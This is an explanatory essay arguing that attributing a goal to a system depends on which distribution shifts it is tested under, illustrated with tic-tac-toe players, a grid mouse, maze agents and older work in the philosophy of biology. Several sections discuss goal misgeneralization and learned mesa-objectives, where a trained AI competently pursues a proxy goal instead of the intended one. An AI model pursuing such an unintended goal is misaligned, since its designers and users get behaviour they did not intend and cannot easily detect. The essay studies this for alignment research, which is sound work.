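# How the Goal Attributed to a System Depends on the Distribution Shifts Used to Test It

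## Defining a goal by what a system keeps pursuing

People attribute goals to animals, chess programs, thermostats and, increasingly, AI systems. By one common definition, a system's goal is whatever it keeps pursuing when its situation changes. For example, a missile counts as aiming at a plane because it turns when the plane turns. Versions of this definition appear in philosophy, biology, psychology and machine learning, but they don't specify which changes of situation count. Different choices can give the same system different goals, or no goal at all.

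Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) compares two machines that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the board and the rules, then searches for the best move with the minimax algorithm, which assumes that the opponent always gives the best reply. The other looks up the board in a table and plays the move listed there. With a good table, the two play exactly alike. If the rule is reversed so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the searching machine still plays perfectly, but the table player keeps making the old moves and loses to almost anyone.

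On Shah's reading, the searching machine looks like it is trying to win and the table player does not. Nobody could have learned this from their past results, which were the same. Because a table can reproduce a record of success, many people prefer to define a goal by what a system does in new situations.

### Why attribute goals at all

We attribute goals to systems to predict what they will do in cases nobody has observed yet. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description is useful because, unlike a list of past winters, it gives an observer some idea of what bears will do as the climate changes.

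Knowing a system's goal helps more with predicting outcomes than with predicting individual actions. Someone playing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves, but can predict who will win. That example is also Shah's, and Shimi and colleagues' *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (2021) collects many more like it. The review covers mostly writing on AI alignment, with some psychology and philosophy, and found no one who denied that a goal-directed system adapts to changed circumstances, at least if it is competent. But this claim is vague, and agreement on it doesn't settle how far the system has to adapt.

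### Policies, environments and shifts

In machine learning, a *policy* is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. An *environment*, or *level*, is one fully specified situation in which a policy can run, such as a game with a particular board, rules and opponent.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step based on the state before, the action and the state after. A policy's score in a level is the sum of these numbers, with later steps counting for less. (A *utility function* is similar but usually scores whole outcomes or histories.) The paper keeps the goal separate from the environment, so that an observer can score the same behavior against several goals.

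*Regret* is the gap between a policy's score and the best score any policy could have achieved in that level. If a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, a machine that loses a game a perfect player would have drawn has a regret of ½. A machine that draws a game nobody could have won has a regret of 0. A low score therefore counts against attributing a goal only when a better score was possible.

The *training distribution* describes which levels occur in training and how often. A *distribution shift* is a change in either, so it need not involve anything new. For example, the distribution shifts if one game in a thousand used the reversed rule during training and half of games use it afterwards. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines shifts more finely, by comparing the interaction of agent and environment before and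 after, one step at a time. Under this definition, it is a shift if obstacles used to move one cell per step under a fixed rule and now move at random or by two cells. Updates to the policy's own parameters don't count. That restriction makes sense for goal attribution, because changing a system is different from putting the same system in a new environment.

A *shift family* is the set of changed environments in which someone tests a goal attribution. Every such test has one, even if the tester doesn't write it down. Saying that a machine has a certain goal means claiming, at a minimum, that its regret under that goal stays low in every environment in some shift family.

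### Behavior and mechanism

Shah characterizes an agent as goal-directed if an observer can predict what it does in new circumstances by working out which behavior would best achieve a particular goal. This characterization depends only on the agent's behavior, not on what goes on inside it, and is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance.

A mechanistic definition starts from the inside. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective which it represents explicitly. Whether it does so is a fact about the algorithm it runs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything. The person who designed it did the searching. (A commenter under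 Shah's post made a similar point about the table player: pursuit of a goal presumably went into making the table. The reply there was that this goal need not be inside the machine.)

Hubinger and colleagues name both notions. The *mesa-objective* is the objective that a learned system uses in its search. The *behavioral objective* is the one that its behavior appears to optimize. More formally, it is the objective that a perfect method for inferring rewards from behavior would recover. Arguably even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, but that objective is only to behave as a bottle cap does, so knowing it is not very informative.

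Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, offer a looser mechanistic definition. A policy has an internally represented goal if it favors certain outcomes and regularly chooses actions by predicting which ones will produce those outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with one learned model that estimates the current state, another that predicts the results of an action, and a third that estimates reward. At each step, the agent generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and uses the reward model to compare them. If the reward model has learned a robust representation of some desirable outcome, that outcome counts as PlaNet's goal. The definition also covers networks that do all this implicitly, with no separate component for reward.

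The behavioral and mechanistic definitions can disagree about a single machine. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* compares this to automata, very simple model computers, some of which can branch into several next states at once. An automaton without branching can imitate one that branches, so it belongs to the branching class by its behavior and to the non-branching class by its mechanism. Similarly, if the tic-tac-toe table player is given a second table for the reversed game, it plays like the searching machine under both rules. A behavioral definition that considers only those two rules then assigns both machines the same goal, while a mechanistic definition still assigns a goal only to the machine that searches.

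Examining a system's internals is also difficult, because very different internals can produce the same pursuit. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tried to show how serious this problem is. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a second classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they concluded that networks do not encode goals directly. This seems like weak evidence for such a general conclusion, because a linear network that separates two clouds of points doesn't plan or search, so Hubinger and colleagues would not have said that it had a goal.

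### Which new situations?

The behavioral definition doesn't specify which "new situations" count, and the table player shows that this choice can change whether we attribute a goal to a system. After the rule reversal, it keeps playing perfect tic-tac-toe by the old rule. An observer who knows only about the reversal could conclude that the machine does have a goal after all, because its behavior exactly fits the goal of getting three in a row and stopping the opponent from doing so, whatever the rules are.

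To rule this out, the observer needs a different kind of change, such as crossing the wires so that a move meant for the left column lands in the right one and vice versa. A machine that searched for ways to get three in a row, and had information about the wiring, would compensate, but the table player would not. The same table therefore counts as pursuing three in a row when judged by changes to the winning rule, but not when judged by changes to the wiring.

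Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red, and that gets a reward for reaching a door. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behavior in all of these mazes, and in any new maze where the doors are red and nothing else is. They lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. If the agent then heads competently for the red objects, it shows goal misgeneralization, the pursuit of a goal other than the one training was meant to instill. A tester whose shift family contained only new layouts would not have discovered this and would have had no grounds for preferring one goal over the other.

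Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids toward a goal square. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance, as one would expect if it pursued the goal square and ignored incidental features of the layout.

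The researchers then added a key that served no purpose. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key about two thirds of the time. Its success rate there was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% without the key, a difference small enough to be chance over 100 pairs of runs. The key's pull is modest, but the tests with keys support the claim that the agent pursues only the goal square less well than the rotation tests do.

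### Ignorance, relativity and the privileged family

When two goals fit the same behavior, people draw at least three different conclusions, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The mildest is the *ignorance* claim, that the system has a particular goal but the observer lacks the evidence to say which. Bellot and colleagues give a similar example, though theirs concerns a system's beliefs. A medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, aiming for the best average outcome. It knows the effects of both in the patients it has seen so far. Two causal models fit all the observations. In both, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, with the same breakdown by blood pressure. Now the AI sees patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under the first model, A works for 20% of them and B for 80%. Under the second, A works for 80% and B for 40%. The AI will choose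 B if it uses the first model and A if it uses the second, and the observer can't tell from the old data which model it uses.

Here the missing fact exists, and a suitable test would reveal it. The same can be true of goals. Arghal and colleagues, citing earlier theoretical work, note that behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter can design the environments and the agent optimizes perfectly, generalizes perfectly and observes everything. They doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions.

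The stronger *relativity* claim is that there is no fact about which goal the system has until someone names a shift family. Suppose the maze agent heads for doors of any color in small mazes and for red objects in large ones. Even if an observer had a complete record of what it does in every possible maze, a test in small mazes would support "reach a door" and a test in large mazes would support "reach something red". Speed is relative in the same way. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the platform, and both are definite, but neither is more real than the other.

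An opponent can reply that a single goal covers the whole record, namely to pursue doors in small mazes and red things in large ones. This reply requires a rule for which patched-together goals are acceptable. Shah wants to exclude goals such as "follow this particular policy" but admits he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory.

Rajcic and Søgaard come close to the relativity claim. They hold that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only shows how a system relates to the framework someone uses to model it. Shifts appear throughout their argument, though it isn't specifically about them. Each question about a mouse that runs after cheese describes a changed environment: Does the mouse want this piece, or would it chase a replacement? Would cream cheese do? What about cheese in a different maze?

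Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take a more moderate position. They write that several attributions of belief may yield identical predictions "in the situations we care about", and that there may be no ground truth about which is correct. For example, someone who has left a keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. They conclude only that there may be limits to how finely anyone can specify beliefs, not that beliefs are meaningless.

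The *privileged family* claim accepts that an attribution depends on a family but holds that one family is the right one, so there is a fact about the system's goal. Its defenders have to say what makes that family right. They could appeal to the conditions in which the system evolved or trained, or to its internal mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues, for instance, hold that an optimizer's mesa-objective depends entirely on its internal workings, and they expect its behavior to follow that objective more robustly than the training objective when the distribution shifts. Someone could build on this and say that the right family consists of the changes under which the system's internal search still works.

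The three views differ on what a complete record of the system's behavior would settle. Someone who thinks the trouble is only ignorance expects the record to end the dispute. A relativist expects the dispute to continue until the parties say which family of shifts they mean, and someone who believes one family is privileged expects it to continue until that family is identified. Nobody has a complete record, so an experimenter who suspects mere ignorance will run more tests, but choosing which tests to run already fixes a family.

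## The shift family written into the definition

An exact definition of an attributed goal has to name the shift family and two other choices that the observer makes: the set of candidate goals, H, and a tolerance, e, which is the largest regret the observer will overlook. Given a policy and a shift family F, the attributed goals are the goals in H for which the policy's regret is at most e in every environment of F. Writing A(F) for this set:

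A(F) = { g in H : the policy's regret under g is at most e in every environment of F }

A tolerance of zero would be too strict for most real systems, because a single wasted step could disqualify a goal. But a nonzero tolerance only makes sense if the goals share a scale. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to infer an agent's rewards from its behavior. They prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which behavior is optimal. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

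Multiplying the rewards by a constant does change regret, though. Dividing every reward by 100 turns a regret of 0.5 into 0.005, which would pass a tolerance of 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a goal *normalized* if the total score always lies between 0 and 1. On that scale, a tolerance of 0.1 means the same thing for every goal.

### What follows from "every"

Enlarging a shift family can remove attributed goals but can never add one. This follows directly from the definition. If a goal is attributed under a larger family that contains F, its regret is at most e in every environment of that family. These include all the environments of F, so the goal is also attributed under F.

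Now take any two families, F and G. A goal passes in every environment of the combined family exactly when it passes in every environment of F and in every environment of G. The goals for the combined family are therefore those common to both:

A(F ∪ G) = A(F) ∩ A(G)

Each family of shifts can yield a clear goal on its own even when the two combined yield none. Further testing can't restore a goal that has failed in one environment. To keep that goal, a tester has to drop the environment or raise the tolerance.

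Amin and Singh use a special case of this intersection. Their experimenter watches an optimal agent in one environment after another. Each time, the experimenter works out which reward functions would make the observed behavior optimal, and keeps only those that pass in all the environments so far. The tolerance is zero, and H contains every reward function within fixed bounds. (How far such experiments can narrow the set is a question for the section on interventions.)

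Averaging regret over the family breaks the rule that a larger family can only remove goals. Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 and a policy has a regret of 0.3 under some goal in the only environment tested, so the goal fails. If the observer then adds an environment where the regret is 0, the average falls to 0.15 and the goal passes. With enough such environments, almost any goal could pass.

Someone who knows how often each environment will come up can still use average regret to estimate how much score a policy will lose overall. But the answer then depends on how often each environment occurs as well as on which ones occur.

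### Why the candidate goals need a limit

A goal that gives the same reward whatever happens fits any behavior, because every policy is optimal for it and has zero regret everywhere. Amin and Singh point out that no sequence of experiments can rule this goal out, and they do not require an inference method to detect it.

Leaving constant reward out of H is not enough, because H may still contain the goal "do what this policy does". This goal gives a reward of 1 whenever the system takes the action its policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The policy optimizes it perfectly in every environment, as long as the reward can depend on everything the policy observes. If H contains either of these trivial goals, A(F) can never be empty. If H contains neither, A(F) can be empty, but then "the system has no goal" means only that no goal in H fits.

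*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a related freedom. It splits a person's policy into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the policy if the planner, given that reward, produces that policy. If any planner is allowed, every reward belongs to a compatible pair, because one possible planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward. The definition with F, H and e avoids this by assuming a nearly perfect planner. As a result, it may assign no goal to someone who has a firm goal and a bad habit.

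*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also makes the candidate goals an explicit input. It defines a numerical measure that an observer can calculate for one known utility function or for a class of them.

### A worked example

A simulated mouse lives on a 5-by-5 grid, starts in the bottom-left cell and has 20 moves. H contains two goals, "cheese" and "corner", where "corner" always means the top-right one. A goal scores 1 if the mouse touches its target at any point in the run and 0 otherwise. Touching the cheese does not end the run. The tolerance is 0.1, though any tolerance below 1 would give the same results.

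Under policy one, the mouse moves up to the top row, then right to the corner, and stays there. If the cheese is always in the top-right corner, both goals fit this behavior perfectly.

The next family has 25 levels, each with the cheese in a different cell. "Corner" fits all 25 levels, but "cheese" fits only nine, because the mouse passes through five cells in the left column and five in the top row, and the two share a cell. In the other 16 levels, the mouse misses cheese it could easily have reached. "Corner" is therefore the only goal attributed for this family.

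In the next test, the cheese is back in the top-right corner and a wall stands directly above the starting cell. The mouse keeps trying to move up and never leaves that cell. It could have gone right first and then up, so its regret is 1 under both goals and neither goal fits.

Under policy two, the mouse first checks where the cheese is. If the cheese is within two steps, the mouse goes there and stays. Otherwise it takes the same route to the corner as under policy one. Six cells lie within two steps of the start, counting the starting cell itself, and none of them is the top-right corner. The family of six levels with the cheese in these cells yields "cheese". Another 13 cells are farther away and off the mouse's route, and the family of levels with the cheese in those cells yields "corner". Combined, the two families yield nothing from H.

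| Policy | Shift family | Levels | "Cheese" fits | "Corner" fits | Attributed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Cheese in the top-right corner | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| One | Cheese in each cell in turn | 25 | 9 | 25 | Corner |
| One | Cheese in the top-right corner, wall above the start | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Two | Cheese within two steps | 6 | 6 | 0 | Cheese |
| Two | Cheese farther away and off the route | 13 | 0 | 13 | Corner |
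| Two | The previous two families together | 19 | 6 | 13 | None |

An observer can fill the gap in the last row by adding the conditional goal "cheese if it starts within two steps, otherwise the corner" to H. This goal fits all 19 levels and the remaining six. It also fits both smaller families, along with "cheese" in one and "corner" in the other, and is the only goal that fits both.

The conditional goal has at least one advantage over "do what this policy does", because it can fail to match the mouse's behavior. It would fail, for example, if the mouse gave up on a nearby piece of cheese when a wall stood in the way, even though there was a path around it. "Do what this policy does" fits any behavior, because the policy determines its content. But an observer can add another condition to the conditional goal after each failure, and a goal with one condition for every environment only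 records the behavior.

A trained agent can also reach an object without pursuing it, as policy one does in the nine levels where it happens to touch the cheese. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. They then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that chose only among moving right, jumping right and moving right-down got the coin in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was pursuing coins. The researchers think it plausible that the agent beat the baseline only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

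The wall raises a different problem because the mouse might be "trying" to reach the corner but unable to find a way around. Regret is measured against the best score any policy could achieve, so it doesn't distinguish a missing goal from a missing capability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead proposes comparing a system's score with what it could achieve by making full use of its own capabilities. A system that is poor at measuring blocks won't build the tallest tower, but it can still count as fully goal-directed if it builds the tallest one it can.

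If the mouse physically cannot turn right below the top row, no policy available to it gets past the wall. By this standard, its failure no longer counts against "corner", but it doesn't count against "cheese" either. The observer also has to decide what the mouse can do before scoring it, and mistakes in that judgment affect the attribution. A score of 1 means full goal-directedness, and a score above 1 means that someone has misjudged the system's capabilities.

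### Levels that separate two goals

Only some levels can help to decide between two goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare a true goal, which the designer intended, with a *proxy goal*, which the system might pursue instead. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy goal scores more than C below the maximum for the true goal.

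The definitions are asymmetric because the researchers want to know whether training in a level would discourage pursuit of the proxy, not the reverse. Every level belongs to one class or the other when C is 0, but with a larger C some levels belong to neither, because the best policies for the proxy do only slightly worse at the true goal in those levels.

If the true goal is "cheese" and the proxy is "corner", with C at 0.5, only two of the 25 levels are non-distinguishing: those with the cheese in the starting cell or the top-right corner. In the other 23, a mouse can reach the corner without touching the cheese. Policy one still touches it in seven of them, because the cheese lies on its route. So a level that can separate two goals in general may fail to separate them for the policy under test. This is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these levels, in full, "possibly proxy C-distinguishing".

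Suppose that, under a third policy, the mouse always goes to the corner but passes through the cheese on the way. In an open grid, it can do this wherever the cheese is without taking a longer route. Both goals then fit its behavior in all 25 levels, so moving the cheese cannot distinguish them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. Two utility functions diverge substantially if, under some distribution of environments, *all* the policies that are best for one are very bad for the other. None of the 25 levels passes this test, because a mouse can collect the cheese on its way to the other target. If touching the cheese ended the run, 23 of them would pass, because a mouse could then reach only one of the two targets. This small rule change therefore does more to separate these goals than moving the cheese does.

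Abdel Sadek and colleagues then define a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*. Each level is either C-distinguishing or non-distinguishing, and the fraction that is C-distinguishing rises from α in training to β in deployment. They are mainly interested in cases where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

On the grid, training might put the cheese in the top-right corner 99% of the time and in a cell off policy one's route 1% of the time, while deployment reverses these figures. Policy one's average regret under "cheese" would then rise from 0.01 to 0.99. With a tolerance of 0.1, an observer who averages would attribute "cheese" before the shift and reject it afterwards. The definition that requires low regret in every environment rejects "cheese" in both cases, since the same levels occur before and after. (Training usually maximizes an average, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove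 that it can therefore end in a policy that pursues the proxy if distinguishing levels are rare enough.)

### Goal misgeneralization relative to two families

Formal definitions of goal misgeneralization contain shift families, usually as a set of training environments and a set of test environments. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, an agent misgeneralizes if its behavior resembles the best policy for the true reward only in training, but resembles the best policy for some other reward function in both sets. Friedl and colleagues require the agent to be optimal for the training objective on the training distributions. On the new distributions, it must be optimal for some other goal and do very badly at the training objective.

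The two definitions can disagree about policy two. Suppose the designer wanted the mouse to pursue cheese and trained it only with cheese nearby, but the test levels put the cheese far away and off the route. The mouse misgeneralizes by Friedl and colleagues' definition, because it competently pursues the corner in the test levels. Under Armstrong and colleagues' definition, "corner" can't be the other reward, because the mouse didn't pursue the corner in training. Only a conditional goal fits its behavior in both the training and test levels, so whether the mouse misgeneralizes by this definition depends on whether conditional goals are allowed.

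The bigger problem is that neither definition formally restricts the other goal. If "do what this policy does" is allowed, then any policy that does well in training and badly afterwards counts as misgeneralizing, even policy one stuck below its wall, and there is no longer a distinction between goal misgeneralization and capability failure. Both definitions are clearly meant to keep that distinction, since they describe the agent as remaining capable, so they need a restricted H.

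### What a shift can change

Moving the cheese and building a wall both change the layout. A shift can also change the starting state, the dynamics, what the system observes, or the system itself.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a collection of levels by means of a *context*, such as a random seed or a list of settings, which fixes everything about a level except the available actions. They sorted 55 test environments by what the context varies. It varies the state, which includes the layout, in 76% of them, observations in 53%, the reward in 36% and the dynamics in 35%. Only one environment varies the dynamics alone. New layouts and new visual effects are often easier to program than new physics, so a tester who picks a ready-made benchmark will probably get more of the former. (Changes to the reward matter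 less for goal attribution, because the observer supplies the candidate goals. If a new reward comes with a new instruction, the instruction is a change in what the system observes.)

- **Starting state.** With the cheese in the top-right corner, policy one reaches it from any cell of the open grid. A family of 25 starting cells therefore leaves both goals standing.

- **Dynamics.** Suppose each move now carries the mouse two cells, or as far as the edge allows. Policy one still reaches the corner. But a mouse that starts in the bottom-left cell can now land on only nine of the 25 cells, whatever it does. If the cheese is in one of the other 16, no policy can get it, so policy one has no regret for missing it. "Cheese" now fits in 21 levels instead of nine, although the mouse visits fewer cells than before. Levels where every policy scores the same reveal nothing about goals, and they can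 make a poor candidate look good.

- **Observations.** Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from station reports. The station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". A capable agent that learns of this stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from its other measurements. If the agent doesn't know about the fault, it will go on answering "no wind", and so would an agent whose goal was to repeat the gauge. To be fair to a system with a blind spot, the observer should compare it with the best policy that has the same information. Otherwise the blind spot counts against every goal that depends on the hidden fact.

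- **The system itself.** Retraining doesn't count as a shift, but a system can also change without it. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy with memory may adapt within a single run, and they treat this as part of the policy. Some cases are still unclear. Covering one of a robot's cameras could count as a change in its observations or as damage to the robot. If it counts as damage, poor performance afterwards is no evidence against the original attribution.

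Friedl and colleagues represent shifts as *interventions*, which replace the probability distributions of chosen variables. For example, an intervention might raise the average temperature from 10°C to 20°C while leaving the causal links between temperature and everything else the same. They define an agent as a map from shifts to policies, so it can respond to each shift with a different policy. The mouse, by contrast, has one fixed policy and can respond to a change only if it observes some sign of it.

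Shifts also differ in how far they depart from training. Kirk and colleagues distinguish new values within the range seen in training, values outside that range, and familiar values in new combinations. As an example of the last kind, a mouse might have met walls and nearby cheese separately but never together. To arrange such cases, a tester must be able to control each factor. In some benchmarks, the tester chooses only a random seed and the program generates everything else, which makes it hard to say which shifts the resulting family contains.

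### Scoring goals by averages

Adam Shimi, who co-wrote the literature review on goal-directedness, proposed describing a system by several statistics over a finite set of environments instead of by a single list of goals that pass. A goal here is a set of states to reach in each environment. For each goal, he records how complex it is, how often the system reaches it, how efficiently it does so, and how well a policy trained on that goal predicts the system's actions. He corrects the frequency for goals that random behavior would reach anyway. He also excludes goals as complex as the system itself, to keep out those that merely simulate the system and list where it ends up.

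He tentatively suggested calling a goal representative of a system if the system reaches it far more often than any other, perhaps twice as often as the runner-up. Leaving aside the correction and the limit on complexity, policy one reaches the corner in 100% of the 25 levels and the cheese in 36%, so "corner" is representative. Policy two reaches the corner in 76% and the cheese in 48%, so neither is representative. Adding the conditional goal doesn't change this, because it fits in 100% of the levels, which is less than twice 76%. Under the definition with F, H and e, however, policy two would have the conditional goal.

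Shimi's statistics keep information that a pass-or-fail test discards, such as how policy two ends up in the corner more often than not. But they depend on the set of environments just as that test does. If the set contains only the 19 levels with faraway cheese, policy two reaches the corner in all of them and the cheese in six, so "corner" becomes representative.

In a later post, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi explained that he wanted to work out which range of behaviors people mean by "goal-directed", not to claim that behavior is the only useful evidence. He thought that checking whether a system has that range of behaviors would probably require looking inside it, because nobody can run a system in every environment.

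## Earlier definitions that specify a range of changes

By the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers of biology and control engineers were defining terms by what a system does across a range of circumstances. The philosophers wanted to know what a homing bird has in common with a homing torpedo, and the engineers what makes a controller "adaptive". Animal psychologists later settled on two particular experiments instead of a general definition.

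### Correlation, plasticity and compensation

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) traces goal-directed behavior to a common cause that makes a response match its environment. Suppose a gunner hits a moving plane. The barrel pointed where the plane was going to be because the barrel's direction and the plane's later position both depended on where the plane was when the gunner took aim. If the plane had been farther left at that moment, both would have shifted left and the shot would still have hit.

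Sommerhoff calls the response and the environment *directively correlated* with respect to the hit. His definition requires a set of alternative values for the earlier variable, here the plane's position at the time of aiming. Each value must lead to a different response and a different environment, and each such pair must bring about the goal. A response paired with the environment from a different value must not bring it about, which excludes goals that would come about anyway, as in the mouse levels where every policy scored the same. The set of alternative values is a shift family, and a wider set means a higher degree of directive correlation.

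Richard Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) defines goal-directed behavior without requiring a common cause. It considers a system in some starting state and defines the *variancy* of its behavior as the set of all external circumstances in which the system would reach a given goal. If this set has more than one member, the behavior is *plastic* and counts as goal-directed.

Braithwaite's family therefore contains only successes. Failures elsewhere don't count against the goal, so his standard is very easy to meet. The mouse with policy one ignores the cheese but runs into it in nine of the 25 levels, so by his standard its behavior is plastic with respect to cheese.

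Ernest Nagel's account, set out most fully in the 1970s, concerns how a system's parts respond to one another. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains it with Nagel's example of the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90% because a disturbance in one part of the body leads to compensating changes in others. Nagel requires both *plasticity*, which for him means reaching the goal by different routes and from different starting points, and *persistence*, which means staying on course despite disturbances. The range of changes in his account therefore covers starting points, routes and disturbances, within the limits of what the parts can compensate for.

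A homing torpedo fits this account. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) describe how the torpedo follows the sound of a ship. When the ship moves, the angle of the sound changes, and several parts work together to turn the rudder. But a ball in a bowl seems to pass the same tests. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if someone nudges it.

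Nagel excluded the ball by also requiring *orthogonality*, which Okasha calls somewhat obscure. The variables must be able to take their values independently of one another at any given moment. A torpedo's rudder could be at any angle wherever the ship is, so it takes a mechanism to adjust the rudder to the ship's position. The ball fails the requirement because its distance from the bottom physically determines the force that pulls it back.

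Adding more shifts could exclude the ball, but it could also exclude a simple torpedo that steers straight toward a sound. A ridge across the bowl would trap the ball before it reached the bottom, and a sandbank would likewise stop the torpedo. It is hard to think of an obstacle that stops the ball but not the torpedo without assuming a more sophisticated torpedo, which may be why Nagel turned to the relations between parts. The ball was a counterexample because everyone had already agreed that it had no goal. Okasha also points out that Nagel, like the biologist Ernst Mayr, assumed he knew which processes were goal-directed and tested his definition against them.

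### Absent goals and multiple goals

Israel Scheffler's *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) raised two objections to accounts of this kind, the first of which concerns goals that don't exist. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, and no signal from either could have corrected their course. Lee and McShea present this as a problem for theories based on negative feedback, in which a signal from the goal guides the behavior. It is also a problem for Braithwaite, because a search that can't succeed under any circumstances has an empty variancy.

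Regret doesn't remove the difficulty. In an environment without a Grail, nobody can find it, so a knight who devotedly searches for it and a man who never looks both have zero regret. To tell them apart, an observer has to include imaginary environments that contain a Grail. That seems reasonable in this case, but the observer then has to decide where the Grail would be and what clues would lead to it, and a knight might do well in some of these environments and badly in others.

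Scheffler's other objection is that a behavior can lead to several results across a wide range of circumstances, even though only one of those results is its goal. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright that shows how this happens. Some freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of a day. According to Wright, this keeps both the light around them and their oxygen supply roughly constant, because the two normally vary together. Experiments with artificial lights can separate light from oxygen, and Wright concluded that the plankton's goal is constant light, while the behavior's function is to keep their oxygen supply constant.

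Okasha thinks that Wright got some of the biology wrong, and that the benefit of following the light is probably something else, such as avoiding predators. The example still works with predators in place of oxygen. Both constant light and avoiding predators fit as goals when the family of changes includes only ordinary days in a lake, but only constant light fits once lamps are added. Wright assumes that the lamps reveal the real goal, although natural selection never exposed plankton to lamps.

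### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea gave up the search for a definition and tried to measure how goal-directed a system is. They define persistence as a tendency to move toward the goal more often than chance would predict:

persistence = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the number of moves, G is the number of moves toward the goal, and R is the share expected to be toward the goal if movement is random. On an open line, R is ½. At the edge of a grid, if only one of three possible moves leads closer to the goal, R is ⅓.

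Plasticity is 1 divided by the slope of a straight line fitted to a plot of path length against starting distance. It is 1 if each extra meter of starting distance adds one meter to the path, and ½ if it adds two.

They first applied these measures to *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel where an attractive chemical became steadily more concentrated toward one end. Over most of the channel, persistence was around 0.04, meaning about 52% of moves went the right way. To measure plasticity, they needed a point of arrival, so they drew an arbitrary goal line across the channel. Plasticity was 0.714 with the line at position 300 and 0.502 with the line at position 100, nearer the high concentration.

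This difference is hard to interpret as a difference in goals, because nothing at either line signaled the bacteria to stop. The two lines select different trips through the same channel. The sample is also biased toward short, successful trips, since it includes only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them.

In the other demonstration, a person had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger. The finger started at the center of a 17-by-9 grid and moved along its lines. Over 40 runs, with the source in different places, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances up to about 12 squares. It was significantly higher within about four squares of the source, where the person could feel the heat. Plasticity was only 0.176, because each extra square of distance added more than five steps to the path.

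Lee and McShea compare every path with a straight line to the goal, but nobody can go straight to a heat source they can't yet feel. Even a perfect searcher with the same finger would have wandered, so the low figure doesn't mean that the person wasn't trying hard. Lee and McShea also warn against comparing the human and bacterial figures, because the environments were so different.

Using the measures also requires choosing a goal in advance. Lee and McShea say that the person measuring has to know where the goal is and decide which other influences to correct for. If a bacterium seeks both light and food, someone interested in its pursuit of food has to correct for the light, and vice versa. The resulting numbers describe how well a system pursues a chosen goal in a chosen setting, and the measures include no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed.

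### Adaptive with respect to what?

In *On the definition of adaptivity*, Zadeh (1963) defines a system as adaptive with respect to a chosen family of inputs and a chosen standard of performance if it meets that standard for every input in the family. The system doesn't have to monitor its own performance and adjust itself to do better, as another early definition required. For example, a heating system that keeps a room within one degree of its target whenever the outside temperature is between −10°C and 15°C is adaptive with respect to that range and tolerance. It may not be adaptive with respect to a range that includes −30°C.

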